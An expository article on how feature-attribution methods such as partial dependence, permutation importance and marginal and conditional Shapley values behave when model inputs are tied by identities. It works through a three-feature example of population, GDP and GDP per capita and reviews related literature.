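# Feature attribution when inputs are defined in terms of one another

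## What does it mean to say how much one input mattered, and which inputs are defined by others?

Feature attribution estimates how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to a prediction. For example, a bank may want to know whether income or age counted more against a loan applicant. The usual methods change one or a few inputs and record how the prediction changes. They assume that one input can change while the rest stay fixed, but this is impossible for some inputs because they are defined in terms of others. GDP per capita is GDP divided by population, so raising a country's GDP while holding its population fixed also raises its GDP per capita.

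A trained model can be treated here as a function *f* that takes a list of *d* numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …), called features, and returns one number f(x), such as a price or a probability of repayment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define a feature attribution as a second list of *d* numbers, one per feature, which divides the credit for f(x) among the features. This definition doesn't specify what credit means or what to compare the prediction with, and methods that differ on these points give different answers. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

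### Partial dependence and the Shapley value

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. To draw the plot for age, an analyst takes a table of real people, overwrites everyone's age with 20, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on the altered table and averages the predictions. The analyst repeats this for 30, 40 and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. If x₁ is the feature of interest and Z stands for all the others, the height of the curve at the value *a* is

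PD(a) = E[f(a, Z)].

*Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) specifies that the average is over the marginal distribution of Z, which is the distribution of the other features regardless of the value of x₁ that came with them. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the curve is a straight line through the origin whose slope is the mean of x₂.

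*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) plots average predicted risk against ST depression, a reading from an electrocardiogram. The risk rises steeply beyond 2 millimetres and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3. The same work warns against using this kind of plot when features are highly correlated, because overwriting one column while leaving the others unchanged treats the features as independent.

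A partial dependence plot describes a model's behaviour over a whole population. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, can explain a single prediction. Start with every feature hidden and reveal the actual values one at a time. At each step the prediction moves, and the feature just revealed gets the credit for the movement. The credit depends on the order, so the calculation covers every possible order and averages. The set of features already revealed at some step is called a coalition. Writing S for a coalition, s for the number of features in it and v(S) for the prediction on the strength of those features alone, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

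φᵢ = Σ (s! (d − s − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions that lack *i*. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before *i*.

Sarpong and Commey work through the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with a hidden feature counted as 0. With two features the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ (v({1}) − v(∅)) + ½ (v({1, 2}) − v({2})).

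With neither feature revealed, the prediction is 0. Revealing either one alone leaves it at 0, since the other factor is still 0, and revealing both makes it 1. So φ₁ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and φ₂ is the same. If a hidden first feature instead counts as 1, while a hidden second feature still counts as 0, revealing the first never changes the prediction, so φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 1. Both calculations are correct, and their results differ because they compare the same prediction with different starting points.

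Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions together. The credits must add up to the difference between the prediction with every feature revealed and the prediction with none revealed. Features that contribute equally must get equal credit, and a feature that never changes the value of any coalition must get zero. The credits for a weighted sum of two games must be the same weighted sum of the credits for each game. But the theorem takes the value function v as given, and for related features most of the difficulty is in choosing v. A model needs a value for every feature to make a prediction, so someone has to decide what values to use for the features that haven't been revealed.

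The marginal Shapley value, which much of the literature calls "interventional", fills in the unrevealed features from the data without regard to the revealed ones. The conditional Shapley value fills them in from their distribution given the revealed features. Suppose the only revealed feature is a person's age, 35. The marginal version may supply the height and marital status of a six-year-old, if the data include children, while the conditional version draws these values from people aged 35. In general, the two versions agree only when the features are independent. At the other extreme, if x₂ equals x₁ in every record, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, although the calculation above used both.

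### Causal graphs and interventions

Neither calculation measures what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. Sarpong and Commey therefore distinguish attribution from causal effect, and they call confusing the two a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses. Discussing causal effects requires additional tools.

A causal graph shows variables as points, with an arrow from each variable to any variable it directly affects. The variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the variable at its head, and in the usual kind of graph no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Equations describe how variables depend on their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and where the knob is set. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1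 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and any meat on the grill cooks according to the flame. Each equation has the effect on the left and its causes on the right, a distinction that ordinary algebra does not make.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes do(X = x) for replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone. Suppose a grill has the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and meat in place. The flame is high and the meat comes out well done. After do(Flame = low), the meat comes out rare but the knob stays on high, because the change travels only along the arrows that lead away from the flame. If we saw a low flame on an undisturbed grill, we could infer that its cause was a knob on low, but we can't infer this when we have set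 the flame ourselves.

### Correlation, causation and identity

Two features are correlated, in the broad sense used here, when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. One feature causes another when some intervention on the first would change the second. An identity is an equation that holds among features by definition, such as GDP = population × GDP per capita. All three can produce similar patterns in a table of data, but each creates a different obstacle to changing one feature alone.

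When two inputs are correlated, changing one alone can produce a rare combination. Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs*, draw population as a common cause of a country's GDP and its carbon dioxide emissions, since more populous countries tend to have more of both. A large economy with tiny emissions would be unusual, but it could exist. When one input causes another, changing the cause alone requires disabling the mechanism that links them. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, use a model in which parental income raises school funding. A government could disable that mechanism, perhaps by capping school budgets, so that funding stayed fixed as income rose.

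An identity has no mechanism to disable. The equation for the flame, gas level times igniter, has the same algebraic form as population times GDP per capita. But a cook can override the flame's equation by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. No policy or accident could make a country's GDP differ from its population times its GDP per capita. The encyclopedia's entry *Causation and Manipulability* likewise separates interventions that physics rules out, such as altering the moon's pull on the tides with no side effects, from interventions that are mathematically inconsistent.

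Identities also produce correlations that are easy to mistake for causal findings. Karl Pearson pointed out in 1897 that two ratios with the same denominator tend to correlate even when their numerators are unrelated. GDP per capita and hospital beds per capita, for example, share population as a denominator. Berrie and colleagues call such patterns tautological associations, and they include the tendency of a change score, such as weight gained, to correlate negatively with its starting value. These correlations describe the data accurately, but it is a mistake to attribute them to some process in the world.

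Identities are common in the tables used to train models. Analysts divide by population to make countries comparable, take logarithms to straighten a curve, and sort ages into bands. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trace other cases to the database query that merges several tables into one. A query that adds up each applicant's transactions, for example, puts the total in the merged table but leaves out the original entries.

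| Kind of identity | Example | What fixes what |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | GDP per capita = GDP ÷ population; body mass index = weight ÷ height² | Any two fix the remaining one |
| Sum or share | Fat mass + fat-free mass = total mass; shares of a day add up to 1 | All but one fix the last |
| Power | x and x² | x fixes x²; x² fixes x except for its sign |
| Change of unit or scale | Length in metres and in feet; income and its logarithm | Each fixes the other |
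| Band | Age and five-year age group | Age fixes the group; the group leaves five possible ages |
| One-hot code | A column of 0s and 1s for each region, with a single 1 per row | All but one fix the last |
| Running total | Spending to date = spending up to last month + this month's spending | Any two fix the remaining one |

The right-hand column matters because some features are tied more tightly than others. Features are mutually constitutive when an identity, or their meaning, prevents any of them from changing while all the others stay fixed. GDP, population and GDP per capita fit this description exactly. Age and age group fit it less well. A person can go from 35 to 36 without leaving the 35–39 group, but not from 35 to 45, and the group cannot change unless the age does.

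A combination of values that breaks an identity is an impossible input. Lee and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant aged 35 whose life stage is "older", in a database where 35 always goes with "middle". A standard Shapley calculation produced this applicant by combining one person's age with the rest of another person's values.

Software can search a table for such ties, as Lee and colleagues' does, by checking whether each value of one column always comes with the same value of another. A regularity found this way may be an accident. In the six rows they print as an illustration, age also determines employment status, but only because just one age occurs twice and both people of that age happen to be unemployed. They list spurious dependencies in small datasets as a limitation of their method. Whether an equation is an identity depends on how people defined the columns, which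 a finite sample cannot establish.

Definitions do not always settle which feature is derived from which, either. A derived feature is one that somebody computes from other features, or that a causal model treats as computed from them. Body mass index is a clear case, since nobody can measure it except through weight and height. Berrie and colleagues observe that, for wholes and parts, the choice of which to treat as derived is often a matter of perspective or convenience. Statisticians usually divide GDP by population to get GDP per capita, but they could equally well use the same equation to compute GDP from the other two.

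Loftus and colleagues apply these points to any explanation that varies a single feature. To plot predictions against one input, an analyst has to decide how to set the other inputs, and most methods hold them at their recorded values. This may be unrealistic when the other inputs depend causally on the one being varied, and it may even be "mathematically undefined if features are mutually constitutive". Their examples are the pair x and x² and the set of GDP, GDP per capita and population. They propose the causal dependence plot, which uses an explicit causal model of the inputs to determine how the others should change.

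### A country in three numbers

A small example makes it possible to compute what each method does with such a set. Let *n*, *g* and *r* be the base-10 logarithms of a country's population, its GDP in dollars and its GDP per capita in dollars. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the identity becomes

g = n + r.

The country to be explained has 10 million people and a GDP of $100 billion, so its GDP per person is $10,000. The table shows it alongside the data.

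| Feature | This country | Mean in the data | Difference | Variance in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* (population) | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| *g* (GDP) | 11 | 11.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| *r* (GDP per capita) | 4 | 3.7 | +0.3 | 0.2 |

In the data, *n* and *r* are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). This may not hold for real countries, but it simplifies the arithmetic. Because *n* and *r* are independent, the variance of *g* is the sum of their variances. The means correspond to a country of about 32 million people with a GDP of about $158 billion, or roughly $5,000 per person. The country in the example has a smaller population and a smaller GDP, but about twice the GDP per person.

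The correlation is 0.77 between *g* and *n*, 0.63 between *g* and *r*, and zero between *n* and *r*. An analyst who discarded one column from every pair with a correlation above 0.8 would keep all three, although any two of them determine the third exactly.

The model's prediction equals *r* for every real country. Here it is 4, which is 0.3 above the average of 3.7, and a Shapley calculation has to divide that 0.3 among *n*, *g* and *r*. The model might read *r* directly, or it might ignore *r* and compute *g* − *n*. These two programs give the same output for every real country, but they can differ on inputs no real country could have. If *g* rises from 11 to 11.3 while *n* stays at 7 and *r* at 4, the inputs describe 10 million people with a GDP of about $200 billion but only $10,000 each. The program that reads *r* still returns 4, while the one that subtracts returns 4.3.

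## What do methods compute when they change one input and hold the others fixed?

The program that reads *r* and the program that computes *g* − *n* belong to a larger family of models. For any number *k*, let

fₖ(n, g, r) = r + k(g − n − r).

Because g = n + r for every real country, the bracket is zero and fₖ returns *r* whatever the value of *k*. Setting k = 0 gives the program that reads *r*, and k = 1 gives the program that subtracts *n* from *g*. At k = 0.5 the model averages the two, and *k* can be any other number, such as −3 or 40. The usual explanation methods give these models different explanations, even though the models agree on every real country, because the methods run them on impossible inputs, where g ≠ n + r.

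### Plots, shuffles and gradients

For one point on a partial dependence plot for GDP, an analyst sets g to 11.5 in every row of the table. A country with average population and average GDP per capita now has 32 million people, a GDP of $316 billion and $5,000 per person, although that GDP shared among that many people would come to about $10,000 each. Unless a country's GDP was at 11.5 already, its row has become an impossible input. Averaging fₖ over the altered table gives

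PD(a) = 3.7 + k(a − 11.2).

The line is flat for the program that reads *r* and has a slope of 1 for the program that subtracts. Someone comparing the two plots would conclude that GDP has no effect on the first program's output and strongly raises the second's, though both programs return GDP per capita for every country.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one column among the rows and records how much the model's error grows. If the outcome is *r* itself, every fₖ starts with no error. Shuffling the GDP column replaces each country's g with another country's g′, which changes its prediction by k(g′ − g). The mean squared change is k² × 2 × 0.5 = k². The same calculation gives 0.6k² for population and 0.4(1 − k)² for GDP per capita. At k = 0, only GDP per capita has any importance. At k = 0.5, the scores are 0.25 for GDP, 0.15 for population and 0.10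 for GDP per capita, so GDP per capita ranks last even though it is the quantity the model predicts.

Astronomers meet the same problem in data from telescopes that photograph flashes of light in the atmosphere. They compute one feature, DENS = log₁₀(SIZE/(WIDTH × LENGTH)), from the image's brightness (SIZE), width and length. In logarithms, this is an identity among four columns, much like the one among *n*, *g* and *r*. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) prefers permutation importance to an older measure, but warns that shuffling such features produces combinations that never appear in nature and that the effect on the scores is not negligible.

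A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input moves by a tiny amount. The gradients of fₖ are −k for population, k for GDP and 1 − k for GDP per capita. Even a tiny change in *g* alone breaks the identity. A real country's values always satisfy g = n + r, so when they change, the terms in *k* cancel and the output changes by exactly the change in *r*.

Integrated Gradients, which Sarpong and Commey class as a path-based method, averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two. If the reference is the average country, every point on the line satisfies the identity, because logarithms have turned the product into a sum. The attributions still depend on *k*, because the gradients at each point measure how the output would change if a single input moved off the line.

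### Marginal Shapley values

Three features give eight coalitions. Because fₖ is a weighted sum of its inputs, its average prediction over the values that the marginal version fills in equals its prediction with each unrevealed feature set to its mean.

| Revealed | Values of n, g, r | g − n − r | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5, 11.2, 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| n | 7, 11.2, 3.7 | 0.5 | 3.7 + 0.5k |
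| g | 7.5, 11, 3.7 | −0.2 | 3.7 − 0.2k |
| r | 7.5, 11.2, 4 | −0.3 | 4 − 0.3k |
| n, g | 7, 11, 3.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 + 0.3k |
| n, r | 7, 11.2, 4 | 0.2 | 4 + 0.2k |
| g, r | 7.5, 11, 4 | −0.5 | 4 − 0.5k |
| n, g, r | 7, 11, 4 | 0 | 4 |

Six of the eight inputs break the identity. If GDP comes first in the order, revealing it moves the prediction from 3.7 to 3.7 − 0.2k. If it comes last, the prediction moves from 4 + 0.2k to 4. The change is −0.2k in every order, so GDP's marginal Shapley value is −0.2k. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the general rule that each feature in a weighted sum gets its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

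| Model | Population | GDP | GDP per capita | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any k | 0.5k | −0.2k | 0.3(1 − k) | 0.3 |
| k = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| k = 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| k = 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

The total is the same for every model, but GDP per capita gets all of the credit at *k* = 0 and none at *k* = 1. With a negative *k*, GDP's credit would become positive.

The same holds for nonlinear models. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that whenever the features satisfy some equation, an analyst can rewrite any model by adding an expression that equals zero throughout the data. The rewritten model makes the same predictions for real cases, but its marginal Shapley values can change. In the country example, the expression is g − n − r, which is zero for every real country. Treated as a model, it has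 marginal Shapley values of 0.5 for population, −0.2 for GDP and −0.3 for GDP per capita. The attributions for each fₖ are therefore those of the program that reads *r*, plus *k* times these three values.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a precise version of this. Marginal attributions are the same for all models that agree on the data only if every function that is zero on the data gets zero attributions, and g − n − r is zero on the data but gets nonzero attributions. They also show that an exact identity is the limiting case of an approximate one. In their example, x₁ and x₂ are two measurements of the same quantity with small errors, and the model is (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃ for some α between 0 and 1. As the errors shrink, the predictions of models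 with different values of α converge, but their marginal attributions remain different.

### What determines k

Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the data, and every fₖ has the same error. More data would not change this, since new countries will satisfy the identity too. So some other part of the training procedure has to determine *k*.

Ridge regression, for example, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. For fₖ this sum is k² + k² + (1 − k)², which is smallest at k = 1/3, so a weak ridge penalty gives GDP a credit of about −0.067. Many analysts first rescale the columns to have equal variance, which moves the minimum to k = 1/5 and GDP's credit to −0.04. The lasso instead penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which leads to k = 0 and a credit of zero. These differences come from the choice of penalty and scaling, not from any fact about the country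 or about countries in general.

Without a penalty, the result depends on the initial weights. Gradient descent changes the weights of a linear model only by adding multiples of rows from the data. All the rows satisfy the identity, so no update can move the weights in the direction that separates one fₖ from another. Training therefore ends at *k* = 1/3 if the weights start at zero, and at a partly random *k* if they start at random values.

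Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study this kind of arbitrariness for groups of correlated features. They calculate how unevenly different learning algorithms split credit between two features that deserve equal amounts. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another, and whichever feature the first tree uses gets a lasting advantage. In their idealised version, the ratio of the two credits is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. The ratio is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The lasso gives all the credit to one feature, while random forests, which average many trees grown separately, come close to an equal split.

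They also prove that no ranking of correlated features can match the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order all at once. They checked the core theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. One of their examples is a credit model that uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining the model with a new random seed can change which of the two ranks higher, and therefore the reason a lender gives a rejected applicant.

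Their remedy is to average the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and report ties where the order is unclear. In the country example, averaging would give a stable answer, but it would still depend on the training procedure. Averaging over random starts centred on zero gives the attributions for k = 1/3, and averaging over lasso fits gives those for k = 0.

### The extrapolation argument

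Statisticians had objected to permutation methods well before this, mostly on the grounds that the methods force models to extrapolate. The best-known statement of this objection is *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; published in revised form with Zhou, 2021). Hooker and Mentch observe that in a model that uses both pregnancy and gender, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model was not trained on pregnant men, so its output for them depends on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate.

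Their main experiment used ten features with known effects. The first five had a coefficient of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were all independent, except that the first two had a correlation of 0.9 in some runs. With 2,000 observations and no correlation, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the features correctly. When the first two features were correlated, the forests and networks ranked them above the three others with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

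A smaller experiment showed why. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was highly correlated with x₁, so almost no training points had a high x₁ and a low x₂. In that region, each tree in a random forest predicted an average of training points from one end of the data or the other. Shuffling x₂ moved many points into such sparse regions and changed their predictions, which made x₂ look important even though it was irrelevant. By contrast, the predictions of a hundred neural networks were very similar near the training data but diverged away from it.

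Later work found that the size of the problem varies a good deal between models. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature experiment. Free shuffling raised the importance of the two correlated features in random forests, as before, but left it close to its uncorrelated level in neural networks. They also computed Shapley values for Boston house prices, in thousands of dollars, using a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the property tax rate got a Shapley value of 448. One of the inputs used to calculate this value had a predicted price of about −1,000. They describe the overall effect as low for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data, although free shuffling still made one feature's importance in the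 network about 300% higher than restricted shuffling did.

Restricted shuffling changes a feature only in ways that fit the other features, which avoids most of the extrapolation. It also measures a different quantity, the information that a feature adds to the rest. By that standard, the correct importance of each correlated feature in the experiment falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9, even though its coefficient stays at 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that this can badly understate the importance of highly correlated features. When features are linked by an identity, restricted shuffling can't change any of them. Population and GDP per capita fix GDP completely, so GDP gets an importance of zero, and the other two features get zero for the same reason.

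The extrapolation argument explains only part of the difficulty with identities. Linear regression did well in Hooker and Mentch's experiment because features with a correlation of 0.9 still vary separately often enough for the data to determine their coefficients. The fₖ models are also linear, but no amount of data determines *k*. A model's prediction for a large economy with tiny emissions may be wrong, but a researcher could in principle find such a country and check. Nobody could find a country that breaks the identity, so a model can't extrapolate badly to such a case because no correct answer exists.

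### The number typed into the program

A defender of marginal Shapley values can accept these calculations but deny that they reveal a fault. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers fed to the algorithm. A country's GDP, population and GDP per capita can't vary independently, but an engineer can enter any three numbers into the algorithm and get an output.

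On this view, the intervention do(X = x) applies to the program's inputs, which are the direct causes of its output. Setting some inputs by hand disconnects them from the true features and leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution. The expected output then equals the average that the marginal version computes, which is why that version is called "interventional". Calculating it doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another in the world.

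They support this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The marginal version gives x₂ no credit, but filling in hidden features to match the revealed ones gives it ¼ when both equal 1, even though the output never depends on x₂. By the same reasoning, the two programs in the country example should give GDP different attributions. GDP gets 0 from one and −0.2 from the other because only one uses the GDP figure.

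Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, also allow one input to change alone, but more simply. They assume that no feature causally depends on another, which they acknowledge makes their approach less general. Because this assumption is about the features themselves, it allows an intervention to change a country's GDP alone, which is impossible. Janzing and colleagues only need someone to change a number in a computer.

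Their defence works for questions about the program. Suppose a clerk enters the example country's GDP as $200 billion instead of $100 billion, while the GDP per capita column, which comes from another source, still says $10,000. The record now breaks the identity, and fₖ returns about 4 + 0.3k. An engineer who wants to know how far such errors could change the output needs to know *k*. So does a manager deciding whether to stop paying for the GDP data, because the program doesn't need it when k = 0.

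Even for these purposes, a marginal Shapley value gives fairly limited information. If GDP gets a nonzero credit, the output does depend on the GDP input, because an input that never affects the output always gets zero. But a credit of zero doesn't show that the output is independent of GDP, since a country whose GDP was exactly average would give GDP zero credit at every value of *k*. Frye and colleagues argue that mixing values from different records is not a controlled study of how a model uses its inputs, because a neural network may behave erratically on the mixtures. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If an explanation method hides pixels by blacking them out, its explanation of a real picture of a dog may mostly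 reflect this tendency. An engineer with access to the program can usually learn more by changing one input at a time over a chosen range, or by reading the code.

Janzing and colleagues also tested their view numerically. They built linear models, computed Shapley values both ways, and found that the marginal version came closer to the correct answer, which they took to be each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. That standard is reasonable for someone asking about the program. But it gives a different correct answer for each of the fₖ models, so the experiment can't show that these answers are also right for someone asking about the country.

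People who receive explanations often want to know about the country, the patient or the loan applicant. A finance minister who learns that GDP contributed −0.2 to a forecast may take this as a fact about the economy. But since −0.2k can take any value, a programmer could have given GDP any contribution, including zero, by using another column, without changing any forecast.

The same freedom can hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The altered network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over people, fell to zero. The other columns contained enough information about sex to replace it. Blöbaum and Minorics, who had helped write the original defence, later wrote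 about this weakness with a third co-author in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). The paper describes earlier work on models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for every realistic input. Researchers made the attribution to that feature disappear by changing how the models behaved on unrealistic inputs.

### What analysts made of the numbers

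An explanation might help people make decisions even if it describes only the program. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with eight versions of the Shapley value. Their 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases 3,735 times, using five datasets on credit, income, maternal health and fraud. In each review, they saw the model's score and decided whether the case was risky. The score usually came with a bar chart of attributions, but some cases had no explanation, for comparison. The layout stayed the same throughout. Participants also rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

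The version the analysts found clearest was an independence-based one that draws each hidden feature separately from its own column. Its odds of a "clear" rating were 1.52 times the average. With the country data, this version would combine the population, GDP and GDP per capita of three different countries even before it revealed any feature's actual value. The ordinary marginal version takes all the hidden values from one record, and its odds were 1.18 times the average, a difference that could be due to chance. Independence alone can't explain the preference, because another version that picks hidden values uniformly from a range also ignores every relationship among the features, and its odds were only 0.79 times the average.

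No version made the analysts' decisions measurably more accurate. Several made the analysts more confident, including the conditional version, which raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. Clarity ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useful. The study also did not test whether analysts understood the attributions as facts about the program or about the case. Their preference between the two marginal versions could not settle how much credit GDP deserves, because both versions give GDP −0.2k for any fₖ.

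## What happens if the related inputs are filled in to match?

The conditional Shapley value avoids impossible inputs by filling in the hidden features to match the revealed ones. If X is a record drawn at random from the data and x is the case to be explained, the value of a coalition S is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

which is the average prediction over records that share the case's values for the features in S. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give a reason for this choice. Someone who knew only the features in S and had to guess the model's prediction would minimise their expected squared error by guessing this average.

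### The country with matching inputs

Every record in the country data satisfies g = n + r, so every input in these averages does too. All the fₖ models return *r* for such inputs. So for every *k*, v(S) is the GDP per capita we would expect from a country after learning the features in S.

Population tells us nothing about GDP per capita in these data, because the two are independent, so revealing *n* leaves the expectation at 3.7. Revealing *g* lowers it. The country's GDP is 0.2 below average, and GDP per capita accounts for 0.2 of GDP's variance of 0.5, so we should expect two-fifths of the shortfall to come from GDP per capita:

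E[r | g = 11] = 3.7 + (0.2/0.5) × (11 − 11.2) = 3.62.

That is about $4,200 per head. Revealing *r* gives 4 directly, and revealing any two features also gives 4, because they determine the third.

| Revealed | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 |
| n | 3.7 |
| g | 3.62 |
| r | 4 |
| Any two, or all three | 4 |

The Shapley value averages the changes over the six possible orders.

| Order | Credit to n | Credit to g | Credit to r |
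|---|---|---|---|
| n, g, r | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| n, r, g | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| g, n, r | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0 |
| g, r, n | 0 | −0.08 | 0.38 |
| r first (two orders) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.213 |

These credits are the same for every *k*, so a programmer can't change them by rewriting the model to use another column. But features that the model never reads also receive credit. The program that reads *r* doesn't use population or GDP, which still get 0.087 between them. The program that computes *g* − *n* doesn't use *r*, which gets 71% of the total. A conditional Shapley value measures how informative a feature is about the prediction, whether or not the program uses it.

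Even as a measure of information, the credit can be hard to interpret. GDP gets a small positive credit although a GDP of 11, taken alone, lowers the expected prediction. The positive part comes from the order in which population is already known and GDP completes the calculation. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, explain this by splitting a prediction into a part for each feature alone and a part for each group of features. The Shapley value divides each group's part equally among its members. For this country, population alone contributes nothing. Population and GDP together contribute 0.38 beyond their separate contributions, because it takes both to work out GDP per capita. All three features together contribute −0.38, because that knowledge is redundant once *r* is known. Population's credit is therefore 0.38/2 − 0.38/3 = 0.063. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values cannot distinguish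 features that are informative in combination from features that repeat one another. Because of the identity, population is both informative in combination with GDP and redundant once *r* is known.

The credits also depend on the other countries in the table. If the variance of *n* were 0.05 instead of 0.3, GDP would predict GDP per capita more accurately. The expected prediction given GDP alone would be 3.54, and GDP's credit would fall from 0.023 to −0.003, even though the country and the model would be the same. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* makes this sensitivity to the data one of its main objections to the conditional version.

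### GDP in dollars and in euros

The extreme case is a pair of features that each fix the other. Suppose a table lists the logarithm of GDP in dollars and in euros, at a fixed exchange rate, and a model returns the dollar figure. Its prediction for the example country is 11, against an average of 11.2. Revealing either column reveals the other, so v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 11 and

φ₁ = ½ (v({1}) − v(∅)) + ½ (v({1, 2}) − v({2})) = ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 0 = −0.1.

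The euro column also gets −0.1, because whichever column comes first gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders. The result would be the same if the model converted the euro figure to dollars and ignored the dollar column, or averaged the two. With *m* such columns, each would get 1/*m* of the total.

An extra column can also change the credit given to features it does not duplicate. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) prove this for an extra column that exactly copies a feature, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Adding GDP in euros to the three country features has the following effect.

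| Feature | Credit without euros | Credit with euros |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| GDP in dollars | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| GDP in euros | – | 0.005 |
| GDP per capita | 0.213 | 0.195 |

Population's credit rises by half, although the new column contains no new information. With two GDP columns in the list, population more often comes after one of them and completes the calculation. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason. If a harmless-looking feature matches a sensitive one perfectly, the sensitive feature's credit depends on whether the auditor counts the harmless-looking one as a separate feature.

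### True to the model or true to the data

Both versions are widely used, partly because Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined their feature attributions in 2017 using the conditional average, but their program, Kernel SHAP, computes marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Lee and colleagues call Kernel SHAP the most widely used implementation.

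Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to the conditional version because it credits unused features. They trained a lasso model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional version also credited the other seven. Shapley's own condition for a credit of zero allows this, because revealing a feature can change the expected prediction even if the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi want the condition to apply to the model itself, so that any feature it ignores gets zero. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes a weaker condition, which guarantees zero only if neither the model nor the density of the data varies with the feature, so no feature in an identity could meet it.

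They also argue that the conditional version breaks linearity. In their example, a feature *y* gets 22.5 from a model that returns *y*², nothing from one that returns another feature, *x*, and 13.25 from the sum of the two models. But they count only *y* as a feature of the first model and only *x* as a feature of the second. If both count as features of every model, *y* gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The discrepancy comes from changing the list of features, as in the euro example.

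Their preferred alternative replaces each hidden feature with its value in a chosen reference case. They prove that only this method meets their own, longer list of conditions. But the resulting combination of inputs can still be impossible. With the average country as the reference, the method gives the fₖ models exactly their marginal Shapley values, so GDP's credit is again −0.2k.

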